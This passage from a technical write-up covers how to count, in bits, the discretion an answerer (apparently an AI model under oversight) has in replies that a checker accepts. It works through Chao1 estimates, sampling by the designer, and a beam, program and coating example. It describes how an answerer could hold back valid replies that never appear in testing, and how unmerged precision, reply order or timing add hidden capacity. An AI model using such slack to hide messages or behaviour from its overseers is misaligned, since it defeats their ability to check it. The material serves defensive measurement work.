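To see where the formula comes from, suppose the number of times a class appears in a sample of this size follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The probability of missing the class is e^−λ, of seeing it once λe^−λ, and of seeing it twice ½λ²e^−λ. Summing each probability over all classes gives f₀, f₁ and f₂, the expected numbers of classes seen zero, one and two times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂).

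Chao1 therefore estimates a lower bound. It is also sensitive to small changes in the sample. If only one class had appeared twice, the estimate would be 12 + 25/2 = 24.5 classes, or 4.61 bits.

More seriously, a sample shows only what the answerer tends to say, a limitation semantic entropy shares. Suppose 1,000 classes are valid, but the answerer gives only 12 of them during testing, each about eight times. No class appears exactly once, so Chao1 adds nothing and the estimate is 12 classes, or 3.58 bits, when the true figure is 9.97 bits. The answerer could keep the other 988 classes for a situation that never comes up in testing, and no formula based on the sample could detect them.

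The designer can avoid some of this problem by sampling candidate answers independently of the answerer and submitting them to the checker. If the format allows a million replies and the checker accepts 50 out of 1,000 chosen at random, about 50,000 are valid, or 15.6 bits. This method misses very small valid sets, and it requires a finite list of possible replies. The length of that list is a safe upper limit on the number of valid replies, which here gives 19.9 bits.

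### Adding up a mixed answer

A single reply may contain numbers, code and text. Suppose the engineer asks for a beam, a small program for three on-off sensors on it, and a recommended coating. The program returns the index of a sensor with the highest reading, which is the array task from the section on programs. The checker accepts any of four coatings.

| Part | Classes | Bits | What the figure assumes |
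|---|---|---|---|
| Three plate thicknesses | 1,000,000 | 19.93 | Each lies from 10 up to 20 mm, and software rounds it down to a multiple of 0.1 mm |
| Sensor program | 72 | 6.17 | Only the outputs for the eight possible readings matter, and software replaces the code with a standard form |
| Coating | 4 | 2 | Software sends one fixed sentence for each coating |
| Whole reply | 288,000,000 | 28.1 | The checker accepts every combination, and the recipient receives nothing else |

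The total of 19.93 + 6.17 + 2 = 28.1 bits is exact only if the parts are independent. If the thickness of the first plate determined which coating was valid, the coating would add no discretion and the total would be 26.1 bits. Dependence between the parts can only lower the total, so 28.1 bits is an upper limit. A projected count on a single formula that covers the whole reply would give the exact figure.

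Failing to enforce the merging is much worse, since delivering the thicknesses in double precision would by itself raise the total to 164.2 bits. Letting the answerer choose the order of the three parts also adds 2.58 bits, because there are six possible orders.

Anyone who reports the total should therefore state the resolution, the equivalence relation for each part, and how many replies the figure covers. They should also state what the software delivers, who receives it, and what else the recipient can observe, such as reply times.

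The report should also say how the designer obtained each number. All three figures in the table are exact counts under the stated assumptions. If a designer used approximate counting for one part, its tolerance would carry over to the total. If several parts were approximate, the total's failure probability would be at most the sum of theirs. A Chao1 estimate for the coatings is likely to be too low, so adding it to upper limits for the thicknesses and the program would give a total that is neither an upper nor a lower limit.
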